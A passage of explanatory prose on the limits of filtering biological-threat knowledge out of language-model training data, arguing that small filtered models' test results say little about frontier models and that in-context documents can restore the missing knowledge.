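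Only a test of the finished model's abilities can reveal knowledge of this kind. The results for one model may not carry over to another, because a model that reasons better can work out more from the same harmless sources. The filtered language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so their low scores are weak evidence about what a frontier model could reconstruct.

A model can also read the missing information when it needs it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions about biological threats, and the models answered well. The researchers point out that a person with a search engine could read the same passages, so the model may add little. That argument is good when one page contains the whole answer, but much weaker when the answer is spread over many pages, because the hard part is then knowing which pages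 to look for and how they fit together.
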